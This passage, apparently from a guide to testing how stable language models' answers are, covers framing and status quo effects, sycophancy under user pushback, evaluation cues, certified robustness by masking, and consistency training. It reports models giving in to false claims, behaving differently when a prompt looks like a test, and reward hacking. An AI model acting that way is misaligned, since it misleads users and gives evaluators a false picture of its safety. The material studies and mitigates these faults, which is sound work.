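| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 |
| "Uncertain" to "yes", or "no" to "uncertain" | 129 |
| Between "yes" and "no" | 42 |

The difference between "uncertain" and "no" can matter to a patient deciding whether to start a treatment. A tester who counted only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have missed this difference, found a flip rate of 0.63 percent, and might have called the models stable.

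The main experiment ran each prompt once, so it didn't measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. But the direction of the changes is good evidence that chance alone doesn't explain them. Of the 2,111 changes that involved "uncertain", 1,982 made the advice more cautious under loss wording, while random variation would have produced about as many in each direction.

All seven models changed their recommendations, at rates from 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4 percent. They also rated the same action as riskier under loss wording, by 0.285 points on average. This gap was largest, at 0.535 points, when the chance of a good outcome was 20 percent, and fell to 0.109 points when it was 80 percent.

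These risk ratings come from the models themselves, so the researchers had three people rate 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced each response. Their average rating of how risky the response made the action seem rose from 3.24 under gain wording to 3.51 under loss wording. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, but the shift is close to the one in the models' ratings.

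### Repeats and conversational wording

To test whether the effect depended on the templates' stiff wording, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times on each prompt. They first paired each gain answer with the loss answer from the same repeat. The recommendation differed in 36.8 percent of pairs with the templates and 34.2 percent with the conversational wording. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero, so the templates' wording doesn't explain the effect.

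Run numbers are arbitrary, so the tester can equally well compare every gain answer with every loss answer. For the conversational prompts, this gave a flip rate of 34.3 percent, almost the same as before. Repeated runs of an identical prompt disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, even at temperature zero. The excess flip rate is therefore about 34.3 − 7.1 = 27.2 percentage points, so most of the effect is not random variation. The baseline for repeated runs covers only three models and 32 scenarios.

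The models' ranking was less stable than the average. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (22.8 versus 32.6 percent). With conversational wording and fewer scenarios, Claude changed its recommendation more often than Gemini (32.0 versus 14.1 percent).

The researchers also tried two remedies on the same scenarios. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative wording reduced the changes from 34.2 to 22.8 percent. Replacing the user's sentence with one that states both probabilities reduced them to 6.7 percent. This replacement turns the gain and loss versions into the same prompt, so any remaining disagreement is the repeat baseline. A developer can use this method to protect users if the software reliably finds the probability in a message, but it doesn't make the model itself less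 sensitive to wording.

These figures don't measure how good the advice was, and a model that always answered "uncertain" would get a perfect score. The four probability levels provide a simple check for this, because a model that uses the probability should recommend an action more often at 80 percent than at 20 percent.

### Existing and proposed policies

Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*, a 2023 experiment with a large, nationally representative sample, shows how to isolate this bias in people. All participants evaluated the same town layout, designed for cycling and walking. Those who read that the layout was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed, and this difference in framing affected ratings more than whether participants were cyclists or regular drivers.

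Early tests on language models copied such experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) asked models to divide a budget between car safety and highways, varying which division it described as the current one. All the simulated participants showed considerable status quo bias. The aim was to find out whether models can stand in for people in experiments, so a human-like bias counted as a success, though it may be a fault in a model that gives advice.

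In October 2026, Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo published a larger test on climate-related advice in *Environmental Research Communications*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of its dilemmas. A political staffer asks whether to require wind turbines to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

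The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent in one-point steps, and presented each case once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That makes 24 · 100 · 2 = 4,800 prompts per model, and 28,800 answers from six models. Another model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

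The models recommended going ahead with a plan in about 70 percent of cases when it already existed and 34 percent when it was new. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Only 6.2 percent of the variation came from differences between the models.

The study's headline figure is an odds ratio of 7.5, which is easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. From the overall percentages, the ratio would be

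(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) = 2.33 / 0.52 = 4.5

The published ratio is probably higher because the researchers compared the two versions within similar scenarios, and pooling easy and hard cases tends to pull an odds ratio towards 1. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reported that models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but the probability of that recommendation actually only about doubled.

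Some difference between the two versions is reasonable. Introducing or repealing a policy takes time and money, and people may have adapted to an existing one. Because the size of the trade-off varies, a tester can measure how strongly a model favours the status quo. For example, a model might introduce the pause only if it reduced the emissions savings by no more than 10 percent, but keep an existing pause that reduced them by up to 60 percent. Time, money and adaptation might explain a small gap, but hardly one of 50 percentage points.

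A tendency to answer "no" can look the same as status quo bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested models on moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost, the models favoured inaction more than people did, and they also leaned towards "no" when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". The table shows how a third question separates the two tendencies.

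| Model | "Should we introduce it?" | "Should we repeal it?" | "Should we keep it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers what exists | No | No | Yes |
| Tends to answer "no" | No | No | No |

The Waterloo researchers also asked for everyday advice and found no strong sign of status quo bias on recipes or home heating. Models were about four times more likely to suggest an electric car to users whose previous car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. This difference may be justified, because such users probably have a charger at home. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that models also suggested electric cars more often to someone who claimed to live in Norway, where they sell very well, than to someone in Canada. In both countries, though, the models suggested electric cars less often than people buy them, which a comparison between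 the two countries alone would not have shown.

### Opinions that the user states

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too readily. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Science* that found sycophancy to varying degrees in all 11 leading systems tested. People also trusted and preferred chatbots that justified their convictions. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to score a sycophancy test, because it may reward sycophantic answers.

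Before writing the variants, the tester has to decide what kind of opinion the user will state. "I care more about birds than about cheap electricity" is a preference, which a recommendation should take into account. "I think the water is coming from the dishwasher" may rest on something the user has seen, so it can be evidence. "I think carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change" is a factual claim made without evidence, so the model's statement of the facts should stay the same.

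For bare beliefs, the tester can state the same content as a question, as a claim and as a firm conviction:

- "Is carbon dioxide the main driver of climate change?"
- "Carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Is that right?"
- "I'm certain that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Is that right?"

The second and third versions end with a question because a model might otherwise reply politely to the claim without judging it. The tester also has to compare the answers by meaning, since "yes" to the first question means the same as "no" to the other two.

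Agreement with a claim isn't sycophancy if the claim is true or if the model would have accepted it anyway. The tester therefore needs users on both sides. For a statement X:

opinion effect = P(model accepts X when the user claims X) − P(model accepts X when the user denies X)

Suppose a model accepts a true statement 85 percent of the time when the user says it is true, 80 percent when the user only asks about it, and 55 percent when the user says it is false. The opinion effect is the difference between the first and last figures, 30 percentage points. Compared with the neutral question, the user's agreement adds 5 points and disagreement removes 25, so a test with only agreeing users would miss most of the effect.

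### Disagreement over several turns

All the tests so far change the input in one step. A user can also dispute the model's answer repeatedly. The model then receives its earlier answer along with the objections, so a test of this kind measures something different from sensitivity to wording.

UNESCO and University College London tested both in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues reports in *AI gets climate science right* (2026) that the researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages. The experiment on disagreement tested 15 of the models using common misconceptions about the climate.

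According to the Russian news article *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the first change was a one-step reframing in which simulated users introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics. This didn't change the models' accuracy. The users then objected confidently and offered counterarguments, and after several rounds accuracy had fallen for all 15 models. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports a fall of 31 to 35 percentage points. A tester who stopped after the introductions would have concluded that these models resist social pressure.

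News reports disagree about how quickly the models switched from correct to wrong answers. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* states that models abandoned correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK reports that eight out of ten shifts to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. The second reading fits the other figures better. If a model that started at 90 percent accuracy abandoned eight out of ten correct answers, its accuracy would fall by 72 percentage points, about twice the reported loss.

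The first objection is the most informative because it could be as simple as "I don't think that's right", which gives a model no new reason to change a correct answer. Later rounds included counterarguments, and giving in to a plausible but false argument is a somewhat different weakness.

A test over several turns needs its own controls. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of changing its answer each time it has to answer again. After five rounds, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, even if the objections have no effect. The tester can measure this baseline with a conversation of the same length in which the user only writes "Please check your answer." Similarly, almost any model will accept a false claim at least once given enough questions and rounds, so the finding that every model eventually did so is weak evidence, and the fall in accuracy is a better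 measure.

The tester should also challenge wrong answers, which a model ought to correct. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and then, when challenged, abandons 30 of its right answers and corrects 8 of its wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 68 percent. Reporting the two rates separately is more useful because it shows that the model abandoned a third of its right answers and corrected 80 percent of its wrong ones. A model that never changed its answers would stay at 90 percent, but it would be useless to a user who had spotted a mistake.

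The climate report also covers translation, another one-step change that should not change the facts. Average accuracy was 88.6 percent in English, 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3 percent in Swahili. But for nearly half the questions, the same model gave different answers in different languages. This share is not comparable with a flip rate between two versions, because testing 13 languages gives each question more chances to get a different answer.

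### Hypothetical wording and alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation measures whether a model behaves as its developers and users want, for example whether it is honest. In 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme for alignment research, spent five days testing whether the results of such evaluations depend on the wording of the prompts. They used MASK to measure honesty, APE to measure whether a model tries to persuade people, and an evaluation they wrote themselves to measure sycophancy.

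GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of each base prompt, ranging from typos and formatting changes to different tones and hypothetical settings. The team ran them on 14 models and had other models score the answers. To make repeated runs practical, they used only two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

Larger models were not clearly less sensitive to the wording, and deeper changes, such as a different sentiment, did not clearly have more effect than typos, although the researchers had expected both. Effects differed between models and between evaluations, and many scores were so close to 0 or 1 that they had little room to move in one direction.

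Much of this noise follows from the numbers. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of a dishonest answer on each of the two MASK prompts. One variation then yields 8 answers and the original wording 40. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.25/8 + 0.25/40) = 0.19

So chance could plausibly explain a change of up to about 38 percentage points for one model and one variation. There are also 14 · 26 · 3 = 1,092 such comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 55 would look significant by chance.

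A more consistent pattern was that hypothetical wording raised the sycophancy scores, and more so for less capable models. The pattern may be real, but the participants warn that they picked it out from many combinations and that a few weak Llama models account for much of the relationship with capability. A higher score isn't necessarily a fault. Encouraging a user who asks about an imaginary business plan does less harm than encouraging someone about to invest, so the scorer should check whether the model's factual judgement of the plan also changed.

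The sprint does support testing with varied prompts. In the sycophancy evaluation, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeated runs of the original prompt. If wording matters at all, a result from one wording may not hold for others. Averaging over several wordings reduces that risk, even when nobody can predict which ones raise the score. Ranking the models by their sensitivity to wording would require a precise estimate for each model, which four runs can't provide. It would also require many more base prompts, because two questions about honesty can't represent all the situations in which a model might lie.

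### Cues that an input is a test

A prompt can contain signs that it comes from an evaluation, such as an unusually tidy scenario, a company called "Example Corp", or a statement in the instructions that this is a test. If a model behaves better when such cues are present, its test results overstate how safely it will behave in use. A tester can check for this by adding or removing a cue while leaving the task unchanged.

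The expected relation again depends on what else the cue changes. Suppose a model manages a company's email and must decide whether to delete a customer's records. If the prompt states that the records are fake, deleting them harms nobody, so a model that becomes less careful isn't necessarily at fault. A cue that only indicates where the task came from, such as the name of a known test set in a file path, makes a better test because the consequences of deletion stay the same.

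If the behaviour changes by more than the repeat baseline, the cue had an effect. The tester should also try a neutral sentence of similar length in place of the cue, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. Testing the cue on harmless requests is a useful second control. Suppose a cue raises the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses from 80 to 95 percent. If it also raises refusals of harmless requests from 5 to 20 percent, the cue has made the model more reluctant in general, which is different from making it better at recognising danger.

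Even in a well-controlled experiment, a change in behaviour does not show that the model recognised the test and decided to behave differently. The cue may only have helped it draw on patterns from its training data, as naming the test set probably did in the *MIRAGE* experiments. The same could happen with safety questions if the training data contained many refusals in prompts that looked like tests. Written reasoning that mentions a test is further evidence that the model recognised it, though such reasoning is not always reliable.

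An unchanged result is equally limited evidence. If the base input already looks like a test, adding another cue may make no difference, and removing one may leave several others. Where privacy rules allow it, the tester can ask people or another model to tell the prompts apart from real requests. If the guesses are much better than chance, the prompts still contain cues, and the test can't show how the model behaves without them.

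## Making answers more stable by voting and by training

A developer whose model fails a stability test can make its answers more stable by voting or by training. Voting means running the model on many variants of each input and returning the most common answer. Training teaches the model to answer variants as it answers the base input. Some kinds of voting also provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no alteration of a stated kind and size can change the answer.

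### Voting over masked copies

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 70 percent of its variants. Its answers to two random variants then disagree 42 percent of the time (2 · 0.7 · 0.3). If the program takes the majority answer over five random variants, that answer is right 84 percent of the time, and two such majority answers disagree 27 percent of the time. But if the model is right on only 40 percent of the variants, the majority answer is right 32 percent of the time. Disagreement still falls, from 48 to 43 percent, so the answers become more stable but less accurate.

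Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify an image by voting over masked copies of it. Their program keeps a few random pixels, hides the rest and labels the masked image with a base classifier. It repeats this with many random masks and returns the most common label.

The base classifier is trained on masked copies, because an ordinary classifier would do badly on pictures with so much missing. Hidden pixels are given a value that no real shade can produce, rather than black. Each visible pixel of a grey picture is encoded as two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s, so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1), while a hidden pixel is (0, 0).

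They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. When each copy kept 45 of the 784 pixels, the vote was right for about 97 percent of the pictures. When each copy kept five, it was right for about 32 percent.

### How many votes an alteration can change

Suppose an input has d parts, each copy keeps k of them at random, and an attacker alters r parts. If a mask hides all r altered parts, the copy looks the same as it would have without the alteration, so the base classifier casts the same vote. Only copies that show at least one altered part can vote differently. Their share is

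Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random mask keeps none of the altered parts.

In the worst case, every copy that shows an altered part switches from the winning class to another one. If the winning class had a share p of the votes, it keeps at least p − Δ. It therefore still has a majority if

p > 1/2 + Δ

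The argument assumes nothing about how the base classifier works or what the attacker puts in the altered parts.

For an MNIST picture with 45 of 784 pixels kept and eight altered, Δ is about 0.38, so the certificate requires the winning digit to get more than 88 percent of the votes. For a 20-word text with four words kept and two altered, the probability that both altered words are among the 16 hidden ones is 16/20 · 15/19 = 0.63. Δ is then 0.37, so the winning class needs more than 87 percent of the votes.

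A class can get at most all the votes, so Δ must be below one half. This limits the certificate to 11 altered pixels in the picture and two altered words in the text, even if the vote is unanimous. Keeping two words instead of four would raise the text's limit to five altered words, but few texts are still clear from two random words.

Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST test pictures against any change to eight pixels. The attacks they tried had to change a median of about 31 pixels to succeed. The lack of a certificate therefore doesn't show that an input is unstable.

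### Estimating the vote from a sample

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, so the program has to estimate p from a random sample of masks. Because the share in the sample may exceed p by chance, the program uses a lower confidence bound, a value that p exceeds with high probability, in place of p.

If the winning class gets a share p̂ of n sampled votes, a bound with 99.9 percent confidence is roughly

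p̂ − 3.09 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Suppose "7" gets 90 percent of the votes. With 1,000 masks, the bound is about 0.87, just below the 0.88 needed for eight pixels. With 10,000 masks it is 0.89, which is enough. This approximation is adequate for planning, but the certificate should use an exact bound for the binomial distribution.

The program should use one sample to pick the winning class and another to calculate the bound, because the class that leads in a sample may lead partly by chance. If the bound is too low to establish a majority, the program can abstain. Even with a valid bound, about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong at 99.9 percent confidence.

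### Column masks against a patch

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign alters many neighbouring pixels at once. The method above cannot handle even a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, because with 45 of 784 pixels kept, about 78 percent of the copies would show some part of the patch.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, keep one vertical column of the picture in each copy and hide everything else. If the column is s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, only m + s − 1 positions of the column touch the patch. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and a column that runs over the right edge continues on the left, so there are 32 possible positions. With a 4-pixel-wide column and a 5-pixel-wide patch, 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these positions touch the patch.

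The program can classify all 32 copies, so it needs no sampling and the certificate has no chance error. Suppose "dog" gets 25 votes and "cat" gets 7. If the patch switches eight votes from "dog" to "cat", the result is 17 to 15 and "dog" still wins. If the vote had been 23 to 9, the patch could have turned it into 15 to 17. In general, for the answer to be safe, the winner must lead by more than twice the number of positions that the patch touches.

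With 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the vote was right for 83.8 percent of the pictures. It was both right and certified for 57.6 percent, which is its certified accuracy. An earlier certified method had a certified accuracy of 30.3 percent.

This certificate covers only one square patch. Eight single pixels, spaced four columns apart, would touch all 32 positions and could change every vote. A tester therefore has to check which shapes of alteration a certified accuracy covers, as well as how many pixels.

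### Faster voting with vision transformers

Voting with columns is slow, because an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide requires 224 runs of the base classifier. It also lowers accuracy. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reduced both problems by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer.

As in the experiments on missingness bias, the transformer can drop hidden patches instead of processing a filler. A column 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of patches, so the model processes only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. Salman and colleagues saved more time by using only every tenth position of the column.

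The table shows their results on ImageNet, with certificates against a patch that covers 2 percent of the picture.

| Classifier | Accuracy (percent) | Certified accuracy (percent) | Seconds for 1,024 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without voting | 76.1 | None | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 with voting | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S with voting | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B (larger) with voting | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
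| ViT-B, columns 37 pixels wide | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth position | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

The ViT-S is similar in size to the ResNet-50, and the researchers trained both on masked pictures, so the gap between them is good evidence that the transformer handles missing parts better. Wider columns raised the ViT-B's accuracy to within three points of an ordinary ResNet-50's and barely lowered its certified accuracy.

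Even so, the best of these classifiers certifies only about 38 percent of pictures. For roughly another third, the vote is right but the lead is too small to rule out a successful attack.

### Masking words

The same argument works for text if each word is treated as a part. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes RanMASK, a method that masks random words and takes a vote among the model's answers. Earlier certificates for text required the defender to know which synonyms an attacker would use, but RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement for a word, including a misspelling.

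It certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, against any change of five words. For SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, it did the same against any change of two words. The difference is unsurprising because news items are longer and many of their words indicate the topic, while a single word may decide whether a review is positive.

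*MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News for several masking rates. With 90 percent of the words hidden, accuracy was 91.1 percent and the median certificate covered five words. A five-word certificate is consistent with the formula for Δ. If a 40-word text keeps four words and an attacker alters five, Δ is 0.43, so the model has to identify the topic from four random words in about 93 percent of the copies.

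The same table gives an accuracy of 96.2 percent and a certificate of one word when only 40 percent of the words are hidden. The formula can't produce that certificate, because the altered word would stay visible in 60 percent of the copies. The certificate must come from a different calculation, and a developer should find out which before relying on it.

Random masking can protect rankings as well as labels. *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank texts, where an attacker might move a document up the list by altering a few words.

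### Insertions and deletions

RanMASK compares texts position by position, so if someone inserts a word at the start, every later word moves and the certificate treats nearly the whole text as altered. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) solves this by deleting each element of a sequence with a fixed probability q instead of masking it. It classifies many copies shortened this way and takes a vote.

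Deletion is enough to protect against insertions and replacements too. If somebody inserts a word and the program happens to delete it, the remaining text is one that the original could also have produced. For r edits, the chance that a copy shows none of them is at least qʳ, so at most 1 − qʳ of the votes can change. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, its majority is safe as long as

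p − (1 − qʳ) ≥ 1/2

Solving for r gives the largest number of edits that the certificate covers:

r = log(1.5 − p) / log q, rounded down

For example, if q is 0.9 and the winning class gets 95 percent of the votes, r is log 0.55 / log 0.9, or about 5.7, so the certificate covers five edits of any kind. As with masking, the program has to estimate p from a sample and use a lower bound.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on detecting malicious programs, where the elements are bytes. The vote was correct and certified against 128 edits for 91 percent of the files. That is many more edits than for text, but the formula can cover 128 edits only if the method deletes more than 99 percent of the elements. A long program file would still have many bytes left, while a 20-word question would usually lose every word. Texts of different lengths therefore need different deletion rates, and *AdaptDel*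 (2025) replaces the fixed rate with an adaptable one.

### Edits that certificates don't handle well

"Which planet is the largest?" and "Of these planets, which has the greatest size?" have the same meaning but differ in most of their words. A certificate that covers changes to a few words doesn't cover this paraphrase, even though users do rephrase questions this way. Similarly, shifting a photograph by one pixel can change the value of almost every pixel, so neither the certificate for scattered pixels nor the one for a patch applies.

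A certificate can cover an edit that reverses the meaning, such as the change from "safe" to "unsafe". If a classifier labels "The film was good" as positive and has a certificate against any one-word change, it must also label "The film was bad" as positive, so the certificate proves that the classifier is over-stable. Inserting "not" can cause the same problem when the certificate covers insertions.

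A developer can check for this by taking some certified texts and looking for a permitted edit that should change the answer. If such edits are common, a larger certified radius makes the classifier worse for the task. They will probably be rare when the task is to find the topic of a long news item, and common when it is to judge a short opinion.

### Certificates for generated text

A program can only count votes if the answers fall into classes. *CluCERT* (2025) applies voting to large language models, using copies of the input in which some randomly chosen words are replaced with words of similar meaning. It certifies that a class label stays the same when a few words change, so it covers sorting texts into classes but not written answers.

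*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to models that write text about images. The method usually adds Gaussian noise (small random numbers) to the pixel values. This noise has no direct equivalent for words, and the paper leaves open how to choose suitable "noisy prompts" for text-based models. Its guarantee therefore isn't evidence that a chatbot's answers will stay stable when a prompt is reworded.

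Even with suitable noise, someone would have to sort the written answers into classes, such as "recommends 5 mg" and "recommends another dose". A certificate for the class would not cover anything else in the answer, such as a warning about side effects.

### Training on the model's own answers

Developers have long trained image classifiers on mirrored or cropped photographs with the original label, and Hase and colleagues did the same with masked texts. Consistency training instead trains a model to respond to an altered input as it responds to the original, whatever that response is, so it doesn't need the label. Researchers first used it on image classifiers and other models that return labels, and later adapted it to chatbots.

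*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares a base input, called the clean prompt, with a variant called the wrapped prompt. The wrapped prompt contains the same request plus a cue that the model should ignore, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. *Position* (2026) similarly describes sycophancy as a model's failure to behave the same when only the user's stated preference changes.

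The first version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Write pairs of clean and wrapped prompts.
2. Have the current model answer each clean prompt.
3. Discard pairs in which the clean answer already shows the fault.
4. Train the model to give the clean answer to the wrapped prompt.

The training minimises

loss = −Σ ln p(next token of the clean answer | wrapped prompt and earlier tokens)

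Suppose the clean answer is the single token "B" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25 after the wrapped prompt. The loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

Because the current model writes the answers, the training data match its abilities and its developer's latest guidelines. Training on an older model's answers can make a model worse. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent.

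### Matching internal activations

The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer, called its activations. It trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt, h(wrapped), resemble the original model's activations on the clean prompt, h₀(clean):

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖² over layers and shared tokens

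The shared tokens are those at the end of both prompts. If the user's opinion comes before the question, these are the question's tokens. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on wrapped prompts but overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to only 65 percent. ACT is meant to train the same effect into the model, so that no clean prompt is needed when the model is used.

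### Results on sycophancy

The researchers trained the models on pairs in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran without extended reasoning.

| Training | Avoids the suggested wrong answer (percent) | Accuracy on unchanged questions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 |
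| Answers from an older model | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 |

BCT helped a little. ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce sycophancy about equally well, which fits their results on the smaller Gemma models better than those on Gemini. For Gemma 3 27B, sycophancy avoidance rose from 67.8 percent to 80.1 percent with ACT and 79.5 percent with BCT.

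A model that ignored the suggestion would still not reach 100 percent, because it would sometimes pick the suggested wrong answer on its own. Gemini was wrong on about 10 percent of the unchanged questions. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one about 3 percent of the time, so the realistic maximum is about 97 percent. BCT therefore achieved roughly 30 percent of the possible improvement.

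They also trained the models to refuse harmful requests hidden inside misleading text. Both methods made Gemini refuse more of these requests, and BCT had a much larger effect. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious.

### A comparison on five models

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues compare BCT and ACT with two new methods. AttCT matches how strongly each token draws on the others, and MLPCT matches intermediate values inside each layer. They trained five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

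Their main measure is how much more often a model picks an answer when a cue in the prompt favours it:

P(picks the answer | with the cue) − P(picks the answer | clean prompt)

Unlike the avoidance rate, this difference is zero for a model that ignores the cue, even if it makes other mistakes. They also used a separate sycophancy test published by Anthropic, on which a score of 50 percent means no sycophancy. The table shows averages over the five models.

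| Training | Effect of the cue (percentage points) | Sycophancy on the separate test (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 90.3 |
| BCT | 23.6 | 79.3 |
| ACT | 1.1 | 79.7 |
| AttCT | 0.5 | 83.9 |
| MLPCT | 5.9 | 83.8 |

The three methods that match internal values nearly eliminated the effect of the cues, but the models remained highly sycophantic on the separate test. They had apparently learned to ignore a certain kind of hint in multiple-choice questions rather than to stop agreeing with users. BCT's average on the separate test depends on one model, Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 91.7 to 46.2 percent while the other four stayed above 82 percent.

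BCT also did much worse here than in the earlier study. Irpan and colleagues report that it raised Gemma 3 4B's avoidance from 62.1 to 74.0 percent on MMLU questions with suggested answers, while Gautam and colleagues found no improvement. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the best run, which may explain part of the difference. A developer shouldn't expect either result to carry over to another training set-up.

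Training against one fault sometimes affected others. BCT on disguised harmful requests more than halved Gemma 3 27B's sycophancy relative to the untrained model. But training Gemma to stay calm when users keep rejecting its answers made it comply with harmful requests more often. Staying cooperative under pressure, which is appropriate with an impatient user, is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

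### Training that makes a fault more stable

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, so it can spread a fault as easily as good behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* by giving models a known fault, then applying BCT, ACT and five other methods.

Researchers made models sycophantic by training them on mathematics problems in which users proposed correct answers and the model confirmed them. The models then often confirmed wrong answers too. ACT increased this sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, and by an average of 18.8 percentage points across all 20. BCT increased it by 10.0 points on average but reduced it in seven of 20 runs, so its effect is less certain.

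Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with the Gemini study to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues began with models that usually answered clean prompts well, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic on clean prompts and so learned sycophancy from their own answers. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the paper's example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which gives the model no opinion to agree with.

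The outcome also depended on the kind of fault. In all 20 runs, ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and reinforces behaviour that is already stable, such as agreeing with the user.

Consistency training may be less likely to increase sycophancy if a model has first been trained against it by other means. In the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions without instruction training, but had almost no effect on it in versions that had learned from human feedback.

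### Learning to ignore too much

A model trained to ignore misleading context may also ignore context that matters. Irpan and colleagues mention this risk. They found little loss of general ability but say their tests were not exhaustive.

A model can learn the mistake from the training pairs themselves. In one pair that Africa and Mani use, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The wrapped version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. A model trained to give the same answer to both learns to disregard a preference that a good adviser would at least discuss. The training pairs therefore need the same equivalence check as the variants in a test.

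A model can also learn a rule that fits every training pair but is wrong in general. In the sycophancy pairs of Irpan and colleagues, the user always prefers a wrong answer, so a model could do well by never choosing the option the user prefers. It would then reject correct suggestions too, and a test in which all suggestions are wrong would not reveal this.

To reduce both risks, the developer can add pairs in which the extra context should change the answer. For example, a user might ask which painkiller to take and then mention an allergy to one of them. The target should be a good answer to the full prompt, including the allergy. The developer should also include prompts in which the user suggests the right answer.

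### Retesting after training

The developer should choose the retest before training and keep its contents out of the training data. The retest must include some kinds of variant that are entirely new to the model, because the five-model comparison shows that new questions with the same kind of cue are not enough. If the training pairs put the user's opinion before a multiple-choice question, the retest can put it after the question, ask for a free-text answer, or have the user object in a second message.

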